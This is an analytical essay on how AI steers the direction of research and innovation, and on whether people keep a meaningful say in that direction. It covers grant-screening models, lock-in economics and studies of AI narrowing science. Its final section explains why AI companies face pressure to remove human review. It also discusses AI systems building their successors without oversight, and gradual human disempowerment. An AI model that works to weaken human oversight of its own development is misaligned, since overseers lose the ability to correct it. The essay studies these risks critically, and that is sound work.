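# Deep learning and human involvement in decisions: can a direction set by AI be kept transparent and manageable?

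## The argument that AI sets the agenda and people lose their say

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks that otherwise take human intelligence, such as reading a text or planning a series of actions. Most AI today uses machine learning, in which engineers supply examples and a procedure that extracts patterns from them, rather than writing out rules. Deep learning is the kind of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers, and the training determines which features of the data matter. Banks use these networks to assess loans, and laboratories use them to pick out molecules worth testing.

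Governments have mostly sought to promote AI by paying for research, training specialists and helping firms adopt the technology. The economists Cantner and Werker (2023), in *The visible hand of innovation policy*, thought this left out the more important question of where the technology leads. They doubted that the direction AI takes is "sufficiently transparent and manageable" for stakeholders, meaning anyone who helps develop a technology, uses it or is affected by it. Their doubt rests on a chain of premises, some stronger than others.

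### From a widely used technology to a lost say

The argument begins with general purpose technologies, which people use across the economy, which keep improving, and which prompt further inventions in the fields that use them. Electricity is the standard example. When such a technology improves, firms that use it have reason to upgrade their own products, and their demand encourages suppliers to improve it again. This loop makes innovation more efficient, but it also gives innovation a direction. Money and skill go to whatever fits the technology while alternatives remain undeveloped, until switching to one costs more than staying with the technology.

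AI is also a method of invention, a description Cantner and Werker take from *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2018). An industrial robot changes how a factory makes a product, whereas a network that predicts which molecules will bind to a protein changes which drugs a laboratory tries to make. This is the basis for the claim that AI is "agenda setting" for present and future innovation. Setting an agenda here means determining which questions, options or research paths anyone considers at all, as distinct from choosing among them. The claim does not require the software to intend anything, only to make some questions easier to answer than others.

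Society may not accept such an agenda. Cantner and Werker are concerned with a technological path that is still profitable but whose results people no longer find acceptable, whereas economists usually worry about a path that has run out of possibilities. No single firm or user can leave the path on its own, so Cantner and Werker see a case for political intervention.

They write that AI has moved from predicting from past experience to deep learning, where understanding or prediction takes place "without any further human intervention". They conclude that innovation policy is "many steps away from having any say" in the development of deep learning, and that every other stakeholder is just as far away.

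This argument combines two separate claims, that AI steers innovation and that deep learning runs without people. AI could steer innovation even if engineers supervised every step of training, and deep learning could run unattended without affecting the direction of innovation. Together, the claims raise the worry that an agenda could form without anyone deciding on it. The chapter supports the first claim with an economic mechanism and the second with a single citation.

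The chapter puts three questions to policymakers and answers each of them:

- How can everyone with a legitimate interest in AI help to develop shared values, the aims and limits that stakeholders have agreed should guide it? Policymakers should involve those stakeholders in writing ethical guidelines case by case, and stop handing the task to expert councils.
- How can policymakers influence both the pace and the direction of AI? They should use "catalytic" measures, which help a new direction get started and then withdraw.
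- How can they make sure that people remain sufficiently involved in deep learning? They should bring stakeholders together in a stepwise process, known as responsible research and innovation, that carries shared values into decisions.

Cantner and Werker concede that it is "still not clear" how such a policy would work in practice.

### What training settles in a network that ranks applications

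Suppose a foundation receives more research proposals than its reviewers can read, and wants a program to rank them. In older machine learning, an engineer first chose what to measure, perhaps the applicant's publications or the length of the methods section, and the program learned only how much each measure should count. Designing those measures took considerable expertise. Deep learning skips this step. The network receives the text itself, and its layers of features "are not designed by human engineers" (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015).

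The arithmetic at each unit in the network is simple. The unit multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight and adds up the results. It passes on the sum if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise. For example, a unit that receives 0.6 and 0.2, with weights of 1.5 and −2, computes 0.9 − 0.4 and passes on 0.5. If a final unit multiplies this by a weight of 10, the predicted score for the proposal is 5.0.

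Say the human panel had given that proposal a 6.0. An objective function measures the error, commonly as half the squared difference, which here is 0.5. Calculus then gives the rate at which the error changes with each weight. For the final weight, that rate is (5.0 − 6.0) × 0.5 = −0.5, so raising the weight lowers the error. With a step size of 0.1, the weight goes from 10 to 10.05, and that change alone moves the prediction to 5.025. Backpropagation extends the same calculation to the lower layers. The procedure repeats over many small batches of proposals until the average error stops falling. Even in 2015, a typical network could have hundreds of millions of weights, none of them chosen by hand.

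The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona runs a system of this kind for its health research program, which draws 500 to 700 applications a year. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes the system in enough detail to separate what people chose from what training determined.

| Element | Settled by | At the "la Caixa" Foundation, 2023 |
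|---|---|---|
| Data | People | Full texts of proposals from earlier calls with their peer review scores, and no personal details of applicants |
| Objective | People | Sort proposals into three classes by score; the bottom class lies below 5.54 on a scale of 1 to 8 |
| Architecture | People | Three biomedical language models that work independently |
| Use | People | Flag a proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom class; two reviewers then read it, and either can rescue it |
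| Weights | Training | The values of the models' adjustable numbers |
| Features | Training | Which patterns in the text count for or against a proposal |

When reviewers at a workshop asked which criteria the models applied, they were told that the models had no specific criteria and relied on statistical similarity to earlier proposals. A more specific answer is hard to give when networks are deep. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton attribute the success of deep networks to the way features in one layer combine into more abstract features in the next. Features built up over several layers seldom have names that a reviewer would recognize.

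The type of data affects how much people choose and how much is left to training. *Deep Learning for Mortgage Risk* (2016) predicts how individual home loans will perform. People selected the explanatory variables used as inputs, and training produces nonlinear combinations of them. An applicant could at least ask to see the list of variables, but no such list exists for a network that reads whole proposals.

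### Testing the phrase "without any further human intervention"

The phrase is Cantner and Werker's paraphrase of Taddy's *The Technological Elements of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) and does not appear there. The nearest passage describes a real but narrow change in how models are tuned. Engineers used to test different model specifications by hand. Increasingly, a program compares the candidates on data held back from training and keeps the one with the fewest errors, which "removes humans from the process of adapting models to specific datasets".

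Taddy holds nearly the opposite view about the rest of the system. He reserves the term "AI" for systems that break a complex problem into many simple prediction tasks, and he thinks dividing the problem this way requires people who know the field. His example is a program that mastered the video game Ms. Pac-Man. Its engineers divided the game into 163 machine learning tasks, with a separate network for each cell of the board and others to track the characters. Businesses lack the written rules that guide such a division in a game, so Taddy expected this expertise to stay scarce even after machine learning had become a cheap commodity.

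Cantner and Werker define deep learning as "combining different elements of machine learning" without further human intervention. This misreads their source, Taddy. In Taddy's vocabulary, combining these elements is what makes a system AI, and people design the combination. Elsewhere the chapter reports Taddy's point about domain expertise correctly, and it even notes that many applications still depend on frequent human input.

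In the grant example, the phrase is true of the learned features but not of the system as a whole. If the foundation had trained its models to predict patents instead of panel scores, they would have ranked the same texts differently. The choice of what to predict comes before any training and involves a judgment about what research is for. *Funding by Algorithm*, a handbook for research funders, notes that the people involved can have different ideas about what a system should do, which makes it hard to settle what counts as a correct prediction.

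A weaker version of the premise still holds. People choose the target and the examples, but not the criteria by which a network approximates the target, and they may be unable to state those criteria afterward. This matters for the direction of research. The handbook warns that machine learning may penalize original ideas because it learns from past successes, and there is a hint of this at "la Caixa". In 2022 the foundation ran its models in parallel with the ordinary selection, without letting them affect the outcome. The models flagged one proposal for removal and two human reviewers agreed, but the ordinary selection funded it. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues say that the project differed widely from what normally succeeds in the program. One case cannot establish how often this happens, but it does show how a preference for the familiar can enter a selection process without anyone deciding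 that it should.

The weaker premise also gives a different explanation for why outsiders have so little say. A ministry has no say in the foundation's screening because the foundation makes its choices internally and need not consult the ministry. That would be equally true if clerks did the ranking by hand. With deep learning, the insiders cannot read off the criteria either. The weaker premise supports Cantner and Werker's remedies better than their own premise does, because shared values can reach a network only through its data, objective, architecture or use. If people played no part in deep learning, a process for agreeing on values could not influence the network.

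### What AI agents have changed since 2023

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Agents have taken over some of the work the table above assigns to people. They can assemble data, write the code for a model, run the experiment and start on the next one. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for each day a human researcher works.

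The company also reached its goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. On that description people still choose the problems, but it is less certain how much else they decide. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The test is demanding because it uses difficult points, though it covers only steps within a project and not the choice of project.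 But a research program consists largely of such steps, so "under human direction" could come to mean that a person names a broad goal and agents decide most of what follows.

So the disputed phrase describes more of the process in 2026 than it did when Cantner and Werker wrote it. This is because organizations have delegated the work to AI, though the mathematics of deep learning did not require them to.

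### Four places where a person can be involved

An organization can delegate one part of a process to AI and not another, so an outsider learns very little from hearing that a human is "in the loop". Direction-setting means deciding, inside an organization, which problems to work on and which experiments to run. A person or system then does the work. Review means checking work or decisions that another person or an AI system has produced. Authorization is the final yes or no on a consequential step.

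Two scientific conferences gave AI very different roles in reviewing papers. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) reports that at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, each of 22,977 papers received one AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI review gave no score and replaced no reviewer, so people still reviewed every paper and authorized the decisions. At Agents4Science, a venue for papers with AI agents as primary authors, three language models scored 253 submissions. The 79 with the best averages went to human experts, who accepted 48. People authorized every acceptance, but the 174 papers not sent to the experts were eliminated on AI scores alone.

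Unlike Agents4Science, the "la Caixa" Foundation has human reviewers check the proposals that the models would reject. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) describes this arrangement, in which a proposal misses full review only if the AI and both human readers judge it weak. Reviewers can therefore still rescue a good proposal that the models misjudge, which would not have been possible at Agents4Science. The placement of human review matters most early in a process, when there are many proposals and little expertise. In the Indian national funding program that *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026) examines, program officers do the first screening under severe time pressure and without an expert committee. A proposal rejected at this stage may never reach anyone qualified to see its merit.

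A person can also be present in a decision process without influencing it. Meaningful human involvement requires a person who has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, and who sometimes does change it. The opposite is rubber-stamping, or approving a proposal without forming one's own judgment. In 2023 the foundation's models flagged 98 of 493 proposals and the reviewers rescued 35 of those, more than a third, so they clearly had authority and used it. It is harder to know whether they were right about the 63 they did not rescue, since those proposals never went to peer review.

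Reviewers have this influence only over individual proposals. They did not choose the training data or the cutoff score for the bottom class, and rescuing a proposal changes neither.

### What it takes to see and to manage a direction

For a single decision, "transparent" has a fairly clear meaning, which is that the applicant can learn that a program took part, what it recommended and roughly why. The foundation has built charts that show how each section of a proposal affects its predicted class. "Manageable" means somebody can reverse the decision, as either reviewer can.

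A direction is a pattern across many decisions, and it includes the proposals that researchers never wrote because they expected to lose. A funder could explain each of its 98 flags and still not notice its program drifting toward familiar topics. To make the drift visible, it would have to publish the system's objective and data sources, and keep a record of what the system screened out, sorted by type of research. It would also need a comparison, such as a sample of proposals that were not screened, and outsiders would have to be able to understand the result. Buhmann and Fieseler argue in *Deep Learning Meets Deep Democracy* that the opacity of AI and the gap in knowledge between experts and citizens undercut the conditions for public debate about AI's goals and means.

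Managing a direction takes more than the power to reverse single decisions. Somebody must have the authority to change the objective, the data or the share of money that bypasses the system, and researchers must still be able to take up other paths without too much difficulty. The foundation's retraining plans show why. The foundation plans to retrain the models each year on the latest call, and Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect the examples of weak proposals to include those that the screening removed, though no peer reviewer scored them. They count on human experts to curate these data. If the experts miss a good but unusual proposal, it will count against similar proposals the following year.

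Timing makes both requirements harder to meet. Cantner and Werker cite a dilemma that David Collingridge formulated in 1980. Early in the life of a technology, people can still change it but do not know enough about its harms. By the time the harms are clear, change has become slow and expensive. A funder that waits for several years of results before checking for drift will already have retrained its models several times on the drifting selections.

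## How AI tools steer the direction of research and innovation

The foundation in Barcelona could drift toward familiar topics because it retrains its models on its own past selections. A whole field of science can drift in a similar way. Each researcher picks the tools and problems that look most promising, and the field ends up with a direction that none of them chose. Economists have described several forces behind this, and some of them can be checked against recent studies of scientific papers.

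### Tools improve where customers pay for it

Cantner and Werker take their account of general purpose technologies from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), who described the loop between the suppliers of a technology and the fields that use it. This loop improves the technology unevenly. As Cockburn and colleagues explain, when one firm's demand leads to a better technology, other users benefit, but the firm can rarely charge them for it, so it considers only its own returns when deciding how much to invest. If private returns match the benefits to society in some fields but not in others, firms invest too little overall and also put money in the wrong places.

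Suppose phone makers and online retailers pay for software that recognizes objects in photographs. Hospitals get better software for reading X-rays as a by-product, but geologists who study a mineral from a dozen samples benefit much less. Nobody at the phone companies decided that radiology should advance faster than mineralogy, but researchers in both fields can see which tools work well, and some will change their research questions to suit those tools.

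### A new method changes what researchers try

Corn breeders worked mainly on better ways to self-fertilize plants, which produced ever more specialized natural varieties, until they understood why crossbred corn grows so vigorously. Then they turned to crossing. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches called crossing "the invention of a method of inventing", because breeders could use it to create new varieties for many different localities. Its better returns were enough to redirect their work.

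Cockburn and colleagues think AI could redirect research in many fields at once because deep learning combines the reach of a general purpose technology with the influence of a new research method. Most research tools have a limited reach. Genetically engineered mice, for example, changed how biologists study disease but have no obvious use in aerospace. Other technologies spread widely without changing how people invent, and Cockburn and colleagues put self-driving vehicles in this group.

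AI tools can influence research without narrowing it. Lenses were immediately useful in spectacles, and in microscopes and telescopes they let scientists study things nobody had been able to see. Cockburn and colleagues expect deep learning to automate some existing lines of discovery and also to make it feasible to work on new problems. Which effect is larger depends partly on what the tool needs to work.

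### The pull of plentiful data

Neural networks need examples to learn from. A medical researcher who can choose between a disease with 100,000 labeled scans and one with 200 has a good reason to pick the first, even if the second is more important. If many researchers reason this way, AI research will concentrate on topics where earlier research or commercial activity has already produced a lot of data.

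The largest test of this idea is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026). They sorted papers into 1,883 topics and examined what distinguished the topics where AI use was most common. AI use had almost no relation to a topic's earlier citation impact, but it correlated with the availability of data. That correlation rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.36 in the deep learning years and 0.43 from 2023 on. In medicine, radiology and imaging were among the most prominent topics for AI papers.

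However, Hao and colleagues used a crude measure of data, counting how often words such as "data" and "dataset" appear in titles and abstracts. Papers that use AI tend to mention datasets anyway, so if the count included those papers, some of the correlation would follow automatically. Even a correlation of 0.43 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation between topics.

They also analyzed 31 million funding acknowledgments from more than 32,000 agencies and found almost no relation between how strongly funders favored AI work in a topic and how common AI was in that topic. Funders may have influenced AI research in other ways, but they do not seem to have chosen the topics in which it spread.

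A target that a computer can easily check may attract research, just as plentiful data does. In *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment*, Thais, Trotta and colleagues (2026) point to GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that searched for structures that should be stable in theory and proposed 2.2 million new crystals. Materials scientists have objected that many of the results are neither new nor useful, and that laboratories could not make most of them. The system used stability, which it could predict, as a proxy for usefulness, which is much harder to compute.

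### How early choices can decide for everyone

The economist W. Brian Arthur's mathematical model of people choosing between two technologies offers an explanation for why researchers would stay on a path after it stopped being useful to them. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) assumed that each technology improves as more people adopt it. A research method can improve in this way when its users write software, share datasets and train students who go on to review each other's papers.

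In a hypothetical discipline, scientists arrive one at a time and choose between an AI method, A, and field observation, B. Half of them are modelers, who would value A at 10 and B at 6 if nobody else used either. The other half are fieldworkers, for whom these values are reversed. Each scientist who adopts a method raises its value by 0.5 for everyone who arrives later.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
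|---|---|---|
| Modeler | 10 + 0.5 × earlier adopters of A | 6 + 0.5 × earlier adopters of B |
| Fieldworker | 6 + 0.5 × earlier adopters of A | 10 + 0.5 × earlier adopters of B |

At first everyone follows their own preference, and the lead of one method over the other rises or falls by one with each arrival, like a running score of coin tosses. A fieldworker who prefers B chooses A only when A's lead outweighs the initial difference of 4, which takes a lead of more than (10 − 6) / 0.5 = 8 adopters. Once A is ahead by nine, every later fieldworker chooses A, and each choice increases the lead.

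One of the methods is certain to win eventually, but knowing all the values in the table is not enough to predict which. If scientists who face an exact tie keep their original preference, the contest takes 81 arrivals on average. If the first three arrivals all happen to be modelers, A's chance of winning rises from one half to two thirds.

The winner can also be the wrong method for the people who come later. Suppose A has 60 adopters, B has 40, and all newcomers are fieldworkers. Each gets 6 + 30 = 36 from A and 10 + 20 = 30 from B, so each chooses A. If the earlier numbers had been reversed, each would have got 40 from B. They would all be better off in a field built around observation, but a scientist who moves there alone loses 6. This is lock-in, and it can happen without anyone making a mistake. Arthur (1983) presented an earlier version of the model in *On Competing Technologies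 and Historical Small Events* and suggested that gasoline cars may have beaten steam cars this way, after one or two gasoline designs pulled temporarily ahead between 1896 and 1898.

The result depends on the sign of that 0.5. If earlier adopters added nothing to a method's value, modelers and fieldworkers would keep to their own methods, and each method would end up with about half the field. If earlier adopters reduced a method's value, newcomers would favor whichever method was behind. Arthur notes that hydroelectric power behaves like this because the best dam sites are used first. Research has both increasing and diminishing returns, since shared software makes a popular method easier to use but a crowded topic leaves fewer discoveries to make. Even with increasing returns, two methods can coexist if the benefit of extra users levels off soon enough. The model therefore shows that research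 could lock in to AI-friendly problems, but evidence about actual research is needed to tell whether it has.

### What 41 million papers show

Hao and colleagues collected 41.3 million papers published from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics because they wanted to study the use of AI in other fields rather than its development.

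They trained the language model BERT to recognize from a paper's title and abstract whether it used AI. They first used papers from eight well-known AI journals and conferences as positive examples and a random sample of other papers as negative ones. They then used the resulting classifier to find more AI venues and retrained it on a cleaner set. To check the classifier, twelve experts labeled 1,320 papers, with three experts per paper, and agreed almost completely. Against their labels, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect. This score combines the share of AI papers the classifier found with the share of its positive labels that were correct. One of the papers it misclassified was about "deep" uncertainty, not deep learning.

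The classifier identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total. "AI" has a broad meaning here. The most common methods include support vector machines and principal component analysis, which are much older than deep learning and which many scientists would call statistics. The count misses any use of AI that authors didn't mention in the title or abstract, such as help with writing or choosing a research question.

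Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.33 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.70 for the others. Teams that used AI were smaller, mostly because they had fewer junior members (an average of 1.99, compared with 2.89 in teams that did not use it).

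Hao and colleagues compared the range of subjects covered by AI papers and other papers. They used a program to convert each title and abstract into 768 numbers that serve as coordinates, so papers on similar subjects lie close together. In each discipline, they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others at random, found the center of each group, and measured the distance from the center to the farthest paper. They call this distance the "knowledge extent". Over 1,000 repetitions, the median was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about two hundred subfields.

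The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied" by 4.63%. But this figure comes from comparing two samples of equal size, not from counting topics that scientists have given up, and a group making up 0.75% of all papers could hardly have narrowed science by that much. A single unusual paper can also change the distance to the farthest point, although a second measure, based on how evenly the papers spread out, also indicated narrowing.

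The study also reports 22% less "engagement" among papers citing AI work. Engagement measures how often papers that cite the same original work also cite each other. Ten such papers form 45 pairs, and if the later paper cites the earlier one in nine of those pairs, engagement is 20%. The 22% difference is relative, so in this example it would mean about seven links instead of nine. Hao and colleagues describe the result as "lonely crowds", in which many researchers build on the same popular paper but take little notice of each other, and so are more likely to duplicate work.

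Yet the papers that cite a typical AI paper cover a slightly wider range of topics (by 3.46%) than those that cite other papers. The narrowing appears only when many AI papers are taken together, as one would expect if scientists making reasonable individual choices kept settling on the same topics.

### Would these scientists have studied something else?

An AI tool steers research if researchers would have worked on other questions without it. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish the effects of AI adoption, and their own checks suggest that much of the career gap between AI users and other scientists has other causes. They matched 11,019 scientists who first used AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who had similar citation records up to then and never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users had 24.45% more citations a year, and in a comparison matched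 on productivity, AI users were 9.61% ahead in papers. These advantages are much smaller than the three- and fivefold differences in the headline figures.

Part of the larger gap may come from how the study defines an AI user. The career analysis counts a scientist as an AI user after one AI paper. Somebody who publishes fifty papers is much more likely to have one than somebody who publishes three, so the definition by itself would make AI users look more productive.

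The evidence on topics has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't show what researchers would have studied without AI. A geologist who has always studied satellite images and now analyzes them with a neural network adds to the cluster of AI papers without having changed her question. Hao and colleagues compared topics with similar amounts of data, similar funding or similar earlier impact, and AI papers still covered less ground within each group. This makes it less likely that any one of these factors alone explains the gap. Finding out whether AI changed what researchers study would require following the same researchers' topics before and after they took up AI, alongside similar researchers who did not.

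AI papers may also lie close together because they share a vocabulary. Abstracts about tumors and earthquakes become a little more alike if both mention neural networks. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) helps address this by counting topics. In most scientific fields, the five most common topics took a share of AI papers that was 20 percentage points higher than their share of other papers. Papers that reported some other method were about as varied in topic as papers that reported none, so using a method is not in itself associated with a narrow range of topics. But because the comparison groups all other methods together, it cannot show whether AI papers are more concentrated than papers using any single new technique, such as a new type of microscope, would be.

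It is unclear whether the narrowing does harm. Hao and colleagues found that subfields covering more ground were neither more cited nor more "disruptive", a measure of whether later work builds on a paper instead of its predecessors. They take this to mean that variety does not hold a subfield back, but their data also do not show that variety helps. AI papers scored lower on disruption than other papers, which supports their view that AI has mostly extended existing fields.

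### When AI narrows research and when it opens it

An experiment can avoid the problem of not knowing what researchers would have done. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) gave AI agents sets of five related papers and asked them for new research ideas. They used five agent designs with five language models and collected 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas. In their prompts, they asked for novel ideas, in one case ideas "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

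The AI ideas were still 7.5% less spread out than human papers from the same areas, and they were more concentrated in all twelve fields except mathematics. They also stayed closer to the agents' starting papers, at an average distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited the same works. Different models and agent designs often produced overlapping ideas, so a laboratory would gain limited variety by switching between them.

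In this experiment, the agents did not take on a cluster of topics from the people who happened to adopt AI, so it is better evidence that the tools themselves tend toward nearby ideas. The comparison is still somewhat uneven, because the human papers had gone through months of work and peer review, while the AI ideas were proposals that no researcher had screened. The models tested are also no longer the strongest available.

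*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) links AI use to more citations and to higher scores on two measures of novelty. The benefit varied with how researchers used AI, and novelty in what they studied was high among those who adapted it closely to the problems of their own field. These results and the findings that AI narrows research can both be correct, because a hundred papers can each combine ideas in an unusual way and still cover only a small part of a discipline.

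The clearest case of AI steering research into less-studied areas is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Determining a single structure by experiment used to take biologists years. In July 2021, they suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, compared proteins that had no known structure before the release with proteins that already had one. Basic research on the first group rose by 15 to 40% relative to the second. Because the release was sudden and mattered much more for the first group, this effect is easier to attribute to the tool than effects found by comparing people who chose to use AI with people who did not.

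Like most AI tools, AlphaFold learned from plentiful data, in this case on proteins that biologists had already studied well. But it supplied information about the proteins that lacked it, which made neglected questions easier to study. A network that reads one more type of common scan does nothing similar for rare diseases. Even AlphaFold's influence has limits, since Hill and Stein found no sign so far that early drug development had moved toward the newly described proteins.

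The effect may also change as AI gets better. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes two models by the economist Joshua Gans, in which AI fills the gaps between things scientists already know. Weak AI can fill only small gaps. It makes work in well-understood areas easier, so scientists do more of it. Once AI can fill large gaps, scientists can work farther from established knowledge and rely on AI to connect their results to it, so novel work becomes more attractive. AlphaFold would fit the second situation, and most of the papers Hao and colleagues examined, which used older methods, would fit the first.

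If Gans is right, the narrowing could reverse without intervention. Tang and Yang's results give some reason for doubt, because GPT-5.4, the most capable of their five models, fell furthest short of the variety in human papers. However, Gans models the questions that scientists choose when AI is available, while Tang and Yang tested what agents propose on their own. Better AI could broaden research as long as scientists choose the questions, but this is less certain where they take their questions from the AI.

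### Do the firms that own the data set the direction?

One objection to the idea that AI sets the research agenda is that software has no aims, and what it makes easy depends on decisions by the people who own it and the resources behind it. Companies choose which data to collect, which models to train, what to charge and whom to exclude, and few organizations can afford the computing power for the largest models. On this view, saying that "AI" sets the direction hides the people who set it and could be held accountable for it.

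Arthur's model can be adapted to support this view. He assumed that both technologies were open to all and that nobody could manipulate them, but he noted that patented techniques and trade secrets break this assumption. Suppose a company owns method A in the example above. The first fieldworker needs a discount of just over 4 to choose A over B. The next needs just over 3.5, because A already has one adopter, and the ninth needs almost none. Even if every early arrival were a fieldworker, the company could deliberately lock in the whole field with discounts totaling a little over 18. With 60 adopters of A and none of B, it could then charge each newcomer almost 26 without losing any of them.

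The owner of B could make the same calculation, so both would have reason to spend heavily at the start. Cockburn and colleagues predicted such a race, in which companies would compete to acquire and control large datasets. They argued that the basic algorithms of deep learning are public but the data often are not, and that an early entrant with more data could keep its lead without a patent. They also drew on earlier research showing that control over tools and data affects the direction of innovation as well as its amount. AlphaFold had a happier result, because biologists had access to its predictions and could turn to neglected proteins. A company that kept such predictions for its own drug programs would have steered research quite differently.

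The objection is right about responsibility but incomplete. Anyone can use support vector machines and principal component analysis, two of the most common methods in the papers that Hao and colleagues studied, without a company's permission. Scientists using openly available methods can still cluster in areas where data are plentiful. Companies also do not choose all the effects of what they build. The phone makers who paid for image recognition had no plan for radiology and would have had no reason to consider mineralogy.

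Both accounts can therefore be true of the same field. Companies decide which tools exist and on what terms they can be used, and thousands of researchers respond, each for their own reasons. When a tool becomes more valuable with each new user, the researchers' responses can turn a company's small early decision into the direction of a whole field, whether or not the company intended it. Cantner and Werker's phrase "agenda setting" describes this combined effect well enough.

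The two accounts lead to different predictions about what would happen if a company opened its data to everyone. The company would lose much of its power to charge for access or shut out rivals. Researchers would still be drawn to well-documented problems, and this tendency might grow stronger because more of them could afford to work on those problems.

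## Why organizations take people out of decisions: the case of AI companies

Better AI may broaden research as long as scientists choose the questions, but scientists do not control that alone. Their employers decide which steps a person carries out, and in an organization that uses fast AI, each step that waits for a person holds up more work. AI companies have met this problem early because they use their own models to build the next ones. Two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, have published figures on how much of this work they have handed over to their models.

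### Why the last human steps cost the most

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as far as the other parts allow. The same arithmetic applies to an organization. If p is the share of a process, measured in time, that AI takes over, and s is how many times faster AI does it, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose a research project takes people 100 hours, and AI works 20 times as fast as they do. If AI takes over 90 hours of the work, it finishes that part in 4.5 hours. People still spend 10 hours on the rest, so the project takes 14.5 hours and runs about 7 times as fast. If people do only one hour of the work, the project takes just under 6 hours and runs about 17 times as fast.

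| Human hours kept | AI hours | Total hours | Speedup | Time saved by automating one more human hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 52.5 | 1.9 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 4.5 | 14.5 | 6.9 | 6.6% |
| 5 | 4.75 | 9.75 | 10.3 | 9.7% |
| 1 | 4.95 | 5.95 | 16.8 | 16% |

An hour of human attention was 1% of the original project's total time. Once people keep only one hour, automating it shortens the project by 16%. Faster AI adds to the pressure to automate the remaining human work. With ten human hours left, doubling the AI's speed shortens the project from 14.5 hours to 12.25, while handing five of those hours to the AI shortens it to 9.75.

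Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review became a new bottleneck as staff produced more code. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites another Anthropic report, which found that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

That 80% overstates the loss, because Amdahl's formula treats the wait as idle time. While an agent waits for a person, the chips it would have used can work on another project. The slowest step may also be one that involves no people. If 60 of the 100 hours were computing time that no model could shorten, the project would still take 71.5 hours with AI, and automating the last ten human hours would save only 13% of that. Experiments on large AI models need a great deal of computing, so a company loses little by letting a person think for a day about an experiment that will run for a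 month.

Speed also changes whether review saves time. Suppose five of the ten human hours go to review, and without review one project in five would have a flaw that forces the team to repeat it. When people did everything, a project without review took an average of 114 hours (95 for the work and 19 for repeats), compared with 100 hours with review. With AI, a project without review takes an average of 11.4 hours (9.5 for the work and 1.9 for repeats), compared with 14.5 hours with review. The company now saves time by skipping review, even though the reviewers are as good as before. This calculation leaves out flaws that do more damage than forcing a repeat, such as those that harm users, and a company has less reason to count these if the harm falls on other people.

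### Competition and the need for people

A company without rivals could accept the delay. In the table, a company that keeps ten human hours completes one project in the time that a rival keeping one hour completes 2.4. Both companies might prefer that they both keep the ten hours, but neither wants to be the only one that does. The stakes seem especially high to AI companies because they expect a lead to produce a larger one. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's forecast that an early advantage could grow "into a durable lead in AI itself" once models help to build their successors.

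The companies' leaders know about this trap. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan (2026), writes that developers must not let AI systems design and build their own successors (recursive self-improvement) without human oversight. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that a pause by one company would mostly change which company leads. A rule that applies to every company can remove the disadvantage of slowing down first. Airlines compete hard on cost but still fly with two pilots because regulators require all of them to.

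In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from companies to whole societies, where people could lose influence even if no AI system seeks power. They observe that economies and states serve people partly because people steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI does the work more cheaply, competition favors the organizations that switch to it, and those organizations then have less reason to look after people they no longer need. These losses of influence can reinforce each other, since a company that earns its profits with few employees can spend the money on influencing the laws that might have protected everyone else.

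A state funded by oil is the nearest parallel, because it depends less on its taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. But Norway had built democratic institutions before it found oil, and it stayed democratic. Critics can also point out that people would still own the companies and hold the votes, and could tell AI systems to defend their interests. And rich societies already support many people whose labor they do not need, including the retired and the severely ill.

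These objections show that being needed is only one source of influence, and that law and ownership can preserve people's influence after they are no longer needed. The objections are weaker where people have no formal rights. Employees of an AI company usually have no vote on what it builds, but the company has to listen to them if it cannot easily replace them. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed an open statement on pacing AI development. If AI agents did most of the research, an employer would worry less about such a statement.

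### How much work and checking AI companies have handed over

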